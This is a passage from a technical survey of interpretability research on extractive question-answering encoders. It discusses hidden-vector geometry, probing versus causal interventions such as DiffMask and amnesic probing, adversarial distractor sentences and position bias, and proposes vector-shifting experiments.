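Fine-tuning can also change the dimension in encoders. *Less is More* (2025) further trained RoBERTa to fill in masked words in dialogues. In the last layer, the average dimension around tokens from similar dialogues fell by 1.19 standard deviations, but for Reddit and Wikipedia text it changed by only about 0.1. This is consistent with the idea that fine-tuning simplifies the geometry of the kind of text it uses, though the task wasn't question answering.

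### Geometry and the choice of an answer

Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, linked dimension to the choice of an answer. They gave multiple-choice questions to 28 open generative models and took the vector at the last position, where the model must produce a letter such as "A" or "B". Each point in their clouds therefore represents a whole question rather than a token in a passage.

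At each layer, they estimated the dimension of the feed-forward step's output and of the full hidden vector. They also checked whether applying the model's output layer to the hidden vector already gave the right letter. Most of the dimension estimates were between 5 and 37, although each vector contains 768 to 4,096 numbers. The dimension of the feed-forward outputs rose to a peak in the middle layers, then fell. On COPA, a test of causal reasoning, accuracy rose sharply as the dimension fell after the peak.

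The relationship was less regular elsewhere. On science and mathematics questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, the paper describes a flatter curve with no prominent fall, but reports that the sharpest rise in accuracy always followed the peak. In arithmetic tasks with Pythia models, accuracy began to rise where the dimension of the full hidden vector was at a low point. The dimension in the last layer also predicted a model's accuracy poorly, and the correlation disappeared among models that beat the baseline.

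Joshi and colleagues call their evidence correlational. Their accuracy measure tests alignment with the output, and Yang and colleagues found that this alignment rises later than separability. A fall in dimension could accompany the rise in alignment without causing it.

None of these studies of dimension, on encoders or on generating models, measures where an answer's start and end tokens lie.

### A fair equivalent of the boundary question

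For a generating model, the closest counterpart to the start score is the attention that a passage token receives from a copying head just before the model writes the first word of the answer. Let q be the head's query at the last position and x_i the normalised vector of passage token i as it enters the layer. The head computes the token's key as K x_i, where K is a learned matrix. Apart from a constant factor,

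attention score of token i = q · (K x_i) = (Kᵀq) · x_i

where Kᵀ is K with its rows and columns swapped. The vector Kᵀq does the job of w_s, but it depends on the question, while w_s is the same for every input. The token with the highest score must again be a corner, this time of the convex hull of the keys. (Llama models also rotate queries and keys according to position, so for them the argument applies to the rotated keys.)

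We can measure the margin within each passage between the answer's first token and the highest-scoring other token in a head such as Basu and colleagues' attribution head. A consistently large margin across passages would show that the head reliably finds the start of the answer.

Across passages, the equivalent of one fixed direction is one fixed matrix M, which gives each passage token the score

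h_last · (M x_i)

A probe could learn M from some passages and be tested on finding the start in others. With 4,096 numbers per token, an unrestricted M has about 16.8 million entries, so controls with random labels would be even more important than for an ordinary linear probe. Restricting M to the form that a single attention head can compute would make the probe less able to fit random labels.

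The end of the answer has no such counterpart in the passage. After writing "SQuAD dataset", the model either stops or continues, depending on the vector at the last position of its reply. A probe for the end should therefore take the reply's vectors as input and predict whether the next token ends the reply.

Another experiment could test whether the passage tokens themselves come to mark the answer. The model would read the passage, then the question, then the passage again, so passage tokens could attend to the question only in the second copy. If a linear probe for the answer's start does much better on the second copy, even when the rival tokens are answers to other questions about the same passage, the question has changed the vectors in a way that marks the start. Repeating the test with an unrelated question would show how much of the improvement comes from reading the passage twice.

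## Whether the geometry explains the model's answers

Three claims about the geometry of hidden vectors are easy to confuse. The first is that the geometry accompanies the answer, meaning that the start and end tokens usually lie apart from the others. The second is that it predicts the answer, meaning that someone who saw only the vectors could tell which token the model will choose, or whether the choice will be right. The third is that it produces the answer, meaning that moving the vectors changes the choice.

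The high weights that Bunch and colleagues measured in DistilBERT show only that the geometry occurs alongside the answer. Muttenthaler and colleagues' cosines predict, to some extent, whether an answer is right. Neither study moved a vector to test whether the model's answer would change.

In the last layer, the scores w_s · h and w_e · h determine the chosen span, so token positions along w_s and w_e determine the answer by construction, and no intervention is needed to show this. Interventions are still needed to test whether a token's distance from the other token vectors affects the answer. They are also needed for the geometry of earlier layers, because later layers still transform those vectors.

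### Replacing hidden vectors layer by layer

De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, looked for the hidden vectors that a span model can do without. The model was BERT-large, which has 24 layers, fine-tuned on SQuAD 1.1. Their method, DiffMask, works as follows at a given layer:

1. A small neural network takes each token's hidden vector h and outputs a number z between 0 and 1, where 0 means that the model doesn't need the vector.
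2. The method replaces h with z × h + (1 − z) × b. The baseline vector b is the same for all tokens, and the method learns it for each layer.
3. The remaining layers process the new vectors and give new start and end probabilities.
4. Training adjusts the small network and b to replace as many vectors as possible while the probabilities stay close to the original ones.

DiffMask uses a small network to avoid what De Cao and colleagues call hindsight bias. In one passage, the Broncos practised at Stanford University and stayed at the Santa Clara Marriott, and the question is where they practised. A search for the smallest sufficient input keeps little more than the answer and drops even the question, because BERT marks "Stanford University" when given nothing else. This doesn't explain how BERT chose between the two places when it had the whole passage. DiffMask's network uses the hidden vectors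 to select which words to keep, with the same weights for every input, so it can't tailor its selection to one example.

After layer 9, DiffMask could replace more than half of the hidden vectors, and the share rose steeply at layers 13 and 14. It kept the question's vectors through more layers than the passage's, and kept the separator tokens' vectors in every layer except the last. A second version used the hidden vectors to decide which input tokens were unnecessary. This version needed 13 to 16 layers to discard "Santa Clara Marriott".

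Replacing this many vectors greatly changes the shape of the token cloud. If 70 of 120 tokens receive the same vector b, they collapse to a single point, which changes the distances, the weights and the convex hull. The answer stays nearly the same, so from the middle layers on it can't depend much on the cloud's overall shape. It could still depend on where the tokens that weren't replaced lie.

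"Nearly the same" is a loose standard here, because the target was a divergence below 1 between the old and new probabilities. Within that limit, a token's probability could fall from close to 1 to 0.37. DiffMask may also keep unnecessary vectors that the small network failed to identify.

When BERT answered wrongly, the second version still kept the true answer's tokens about 60% of the time. De Cao and colleagues suggest that the model still evaluates other possible answers. A simpler explanation is that the mask has to preserve all the probabilities, so a runner-up's tokens have to stay if it has a probability of 0.3, for example.

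DiffMask also did better than integrated gradients, the method Ramnath and colleagues used, on an artificial task where the true importance of each hidden vector was known. A small network had to decide which of two digits occurs more often in a sequence. The average divergence from the true importance was 0.00 for DiffMask and 0.27 for integrated gradients.

### Information that a model contains but doesn't use

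Amnesic probing tests whether a model uses a property that a probe can read from its vectors. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear classifier to predict the property, then removed the directions it used from every vector. They repeated both steps on the resulting vectors until no classifier did noticeably better than always choosing the most common label. If the model performs worse without the property, it may have been using that property. They also removed the same number of random directions to check whether that harmed performance as much.

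They applied this to the last layer of BERT-base before any fine-tuning. The task was to predict each word from its own vector, which BERT does with about 94% accuracy.

| Property removed | Most common label | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction after removal | Word prediction, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 13.2 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
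| Part of speech, 12 classes | 31.8 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Entity type | 86.1 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A linear probe can find where phrases start and end, but removing this information didn't reduce the model's accuracy. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how important a property was to the model.

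The results on phrase boundaries are the most relevant to answer boundaries, but they cover only the information that the word-prediction layer uses from the last hidden vectors. When the researchers hid the word to be predicted and removed phrase-boundary information from earlier layers, removing phrase starts had some effect in layers 5 and 7, and removing phrase ends had some effect in layer 6. A property can therefore go unused after the last layer because earlier layers have already used it.

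Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, found that the original removal method also destroys other information. In two of their three cases, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property. Mean projection, a gentler method, removes one direction for each class, which runs from the average of all other vectors to the average of that class. Removing the directions for the 45 parts of speech this way lowered word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 65.4%, while removing 45 random directions lowered it only to 93.9%. They didn't repeat the phrase tests.

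Mean projection would be easy to apply to start tokens, since one direction separates their average from that of the other tokens. In the last layer, removing the w_s direction from the token vectors predictably makes every start score 0, so each token in a 120-token input gets a start probability of 1/120.

Two studies from 2026 also find information that models contain but don't use. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, probes could recover how deeply brackets were nested, but removing that information barely affected task performance. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* reports that removing a probe's directions from a puzzle-solving network had about as little effect as removing random ones.

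In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) started from a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B and split the model's vectors into sparse features. Removing 16 features that both aligned with the probe and strongly affected the output changed 13% of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing 16 that only aligned with the probe changed 6%, and removing 16 random ones changed 1%. So even when a direction is relevant, the features closest to it need not be the ones that affect the answer.

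### A null result that later work reversed

An intervention can also miss information that the model uses. *What if This Modified That?* (Tucker, Qian and Levy, 2021) tested whether a BERT model fine-tuned on SQuAD uses grammar to choose the start of an answer. One test sentence is "The smart women and rich men who were desperate bribed the judge", paired with the question "Who was desperate?" The answer could start at "The smart women" or at "rich men", depending on how you read the sentence.

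Researchers trained probes to recover the structure of a sentence with two possible readings from each layer's hidden vectors. They then gradually changed the vectors at one layer until the probe gave one reading or the other, and ran the remaining layers on the result. The probabilities for the answer's start depended more on which layer they changed than on which reading they imposed, so the model didn't seem to use the grammar that the probe had found.

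*When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022) reached the opposite conclusion about a BERT-base model fine-tuned on SQuAD 2.0. It found that the model's vectors store the same grammatical information more than once. Either half of a vector's 768 numbers contained nearly as much information about a word's place in the sentence structure as the whole vector (2.7 and 2.8 units, compared with 2.8). A probe may therefore learn to use one copy while the model uses the other, in which case changing the probe's copy has no effect on the model's answers.

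The researchers hid a random part of each vector from the probe during training, which forced it to use all the copies of the information. Using these probes to change the encoded grammar moved the start probabilities in the expected direction. Imposing the correct reading at layer 4 also improved the model's F1 on 288 difficult prompts. So if removing one probe direction for start tokens changes nothing, that doesn't prove the model ignores the information.

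### Reading and use in a ModernBERT model

*Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, November 2026) compares what probes can read at each layer with what the model uses in Laya, an encoder model similar to a span model. Laya chooses between options such as "billing" and "technical". Each option has a name and a description, preceded by a marker token. The model computes one score at each marker and applies a softmax to the scores, much as a span head does with start scores. Its encoder is ModernBERT-large, with 28 layers numbered 0 to 27.

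They moved each name to another option's description so that the names and descriptions would conflict. Their fine-tuned version of Laya then chose the option with the correct name, despite its wrong description, on 59% of 951 questions.

A probe could identify an option's name from its marker's vector in layer 0. To see when the marker's vector affects the choice, the researchers copied vectors from a run with the original names into a run with the swapped names. The table shows the share of the correct option's lead that this restored, for two types of question they hadn't used to select parts of the network.

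| Vectors copied | Layer 8 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Layer 16 | Layer 20 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markers | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Names | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.00 |

The markers' vectors contain the name more than a dozen layers before correcting those vectors makes much difference. After an earlier correction, the markers can still take in the swapped names through attention, which undoes the correction. In a sample of 320 questions, blocking attention from the markers to their names in layers 14 to 17 cut the share of choices that followed the name from 67% to 16%.

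The name's identity is a poor analogue of a start label, though, because it doesn't depend on the text. A closer analogue is whether an option has the correct name, which does depend on the text. A probe for that property began to clearly outperform the matching probe for descriptions only at layer 16, about where correcting the markers began to work. So probes and interventions may agree more closely for a property that depends on the question.

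The researchers also removed the probe's direction from the markers, and the choices didn't change. They draw no conclusion from this because the edit barely affected the scores. The difference between the competing scores has a standard deviation of 18 across questions, and the edit changed it by only 0.11 on average, less than the 0.20 from removing a random direction. Any removal experiment on start tokens should also check how much the edit changes the scores, because an edit that hardly changes them can't show that a direction is unused.

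### Clear separation without sound reading

Even where the geometry produces the answer, a clear separation doesn't show that the model interpreted the passage correctly. Training pushes the labelled start token along w_s regardless of which clue the network uses to find it. A model that relies on words shared with the question, or on position, separates its chosen token just as clearly. This fits van Aken and colleagues' observation that some wrong answers went through all the usual phases.

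In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017), Jia and Liang showed how much the models of the time relied on matching words. They added a sentence to the end of each SQuAD paragraph that resembled the question but didn't answer it. To write each sentence, they changed names, numbers and other words in the question, invented an answer of the right type, and combined the two into a statement. Crowdworkers then corrected the grammar.

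One question asks which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. A model correctly answered "John Elway", but switched to "Jeff Dean" after the researchers added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV". The table gives average F1 scores.

| | Original paragraph | One added sentence, chosen at random | The most harmful of up to five sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
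| 16 models | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| Humans | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

These models predate BERT, so their scores are out of date. But any span model that makes the same mistake must give "Jeff" a high start score, and a plot of its last layer could show "Jeff" clearly separated from the other tokens.

Position can mislead a model in the same way. In *Look at the First Sentence*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained BERT-base on the 28,263 SQuAD questions whose answers are in the first sentence of the passage. Its F1 on the development set was 37.48, compared with 85.06 after training on a random sample of the same size. The biased model scored 85.81 when the answer was in the first sentence and 12.12 when it wasn't. A training method that accounts for where answers usually occur raised the overall score to 81.64.

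The bias did show up in the hidden vectors. Ko and colleagues measured the cosine between each token's input vector and its last-layer vector. In the biased model, this cosine was higher than in the ordinary model for the first few tokens of the passage, then dropped. It also correlated more strongly with the start scores, especially in the last few layers. But they found this by comparing the two models, and couldn't have seen it from the chosen token's separation in either model alone.

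Recent encoders still use shortcuts of this kind. Laya, for example, relied more on names than on descriptions. Khan and colleagues reduced the share of choices that followed the name to 11% by also training on examples with changed names. When they blocked attention to the descriptions in layers 14 to 17 of the retrained model, the share returned to 56%. The model could still use the names, but the descriptions normally had more influence.

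To find out what a separation depends on, researchers have to change the input and check whether the same token still stands out. They could add a misleading sentence and compare the start margins before and after. To test the effect of the answer's position, they could use the groups from *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025), which sorts 92,749 SQuAD 2.0 questions by where the answer begins.

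### An experiment that moves one token

None of these interventions separates a token's distance from the cloud from its position along w_s. An experiment could do this by moving one token's vector by the same length δ in three directions and comparing the effects on the answer. Let m be the average of the input's token vectors at some layer and h the vector to be moved. The outward direction r is what remains of h − m after removing its components in the plane of w_s and w_e, scaled to length 1. The three moves are

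along the start vector: h + δ × w_s / |w_s|

along the end vector: h + δ × w_e / |w_e|

outward: h + δ × r

In the last layer, we can calculate the results in advance. Moving a token's vector a distance δ along w_s raises its start score by δ × |w_s|, and moving it outward leaves the score unchanged. Suppose again that every coordinate of w_s has size 0.05, so its length is about 1.39. A move of 7 along w_s then adds 9.7 to the start score, which raises a start probability of 0.001 to about 0.94.

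The last layer therefore serves mainly to check that the code works. The main test is in the earlier layers, where the experimenter moves a token's vector along w_s and lets the remaining layers run. It would be best to move an ordinary token toward w_s, to see whether it becomes the start, and to move the chosen start token the opposite way. The experimenter also needs to compare w_s with a random direction and with the direction of a start probe trained on that layer. The probe is needed because start tokens may be separable before they align with w_s.

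| Result at a given layer | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Only the move along w_s raises the start score | Later layers preserve the span head's direction, and distance from the cloud is a by-product |
| The outward move raises it more than random moves do | Being an outlier helps to produce the answer, as a causal reading of the boundary finding would require |
| The probe's direction works but w_s doesn't | The model uses the separation before aligning it with the output |
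| Moving along w_e also raises the start score | The layer may mark tokens as part of an answer before distinguishing start from end |
| All moves, including random ones, have similar effects | The moves disrupt the model in general |
| No move has an effect | Later layers restore the information from other tokens, the vector contains another copy, or the move was too small |

The evidence so far suggests that moving a token's vector along w_s in the last few layers would change the model's answer, and that moving it outward would have little more effect than moving it in a random direction. This is a guess, because the DistilBERT measurement involved no interventions.

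*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that measuring differences between scores can lead to different conclusions about which parts of a model matter than measuring changes in probability. If a token's start probability rises from 0.990 to 0.999, the probability changes by only 0.009, but the token's lead in score over the other tokens grows by about 2.3. The start margin and how often the answer changes are therefore better measures than the start probability.

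The main risk is moving a vector to a place where the model never puts one. Tucker and colleagues suspected this in 2022 when their strongest changes made answers worse. A move of 7 may be ordinary in a direction where tokens have a standard deviation of 5, but it is extreme where the standard deviation is 0.3. The experimenter should therefore try moves of several lengths and also report each length in standard deviations.

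Moving a vector also takes it off the ellipsoid on which layer normalisation placed it. The next layer's normalisation may then undo part of an outward move, which would make distance look less important than it is. To avoid this, the experimenter can remove the learned factors and offsets, rotate the normalised vector by a fixed angle towards the chosen direction, and reapply the factors and offsets. A rotation of about 14 degrees corresponds to a move of 7.

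A safer version uses only vectors that the model has produced. The experimenter chooses two questions about the same paragraph, only one of which has an answer starting with "detention". If the questions have the same number of tokens, "detention" is at the same position in both inputs. The experimenter can then copy its vector from the run where it starts the answer into the other run, repeating the test at each layer. If the model now marks "detention" as the start, the difference between the two vectors at that layer is enough to change the answer.

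An experimenter can then split that difference into a part in the plane of w_s and w_e and a part perpendicular to it, and add each part separately. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares layers in a similar way in Chameleon-7B, a model of text and images. A probe on the full vectors succeeded at every layer, but moving the vectors along a single direction had its largest effect at layer 5.
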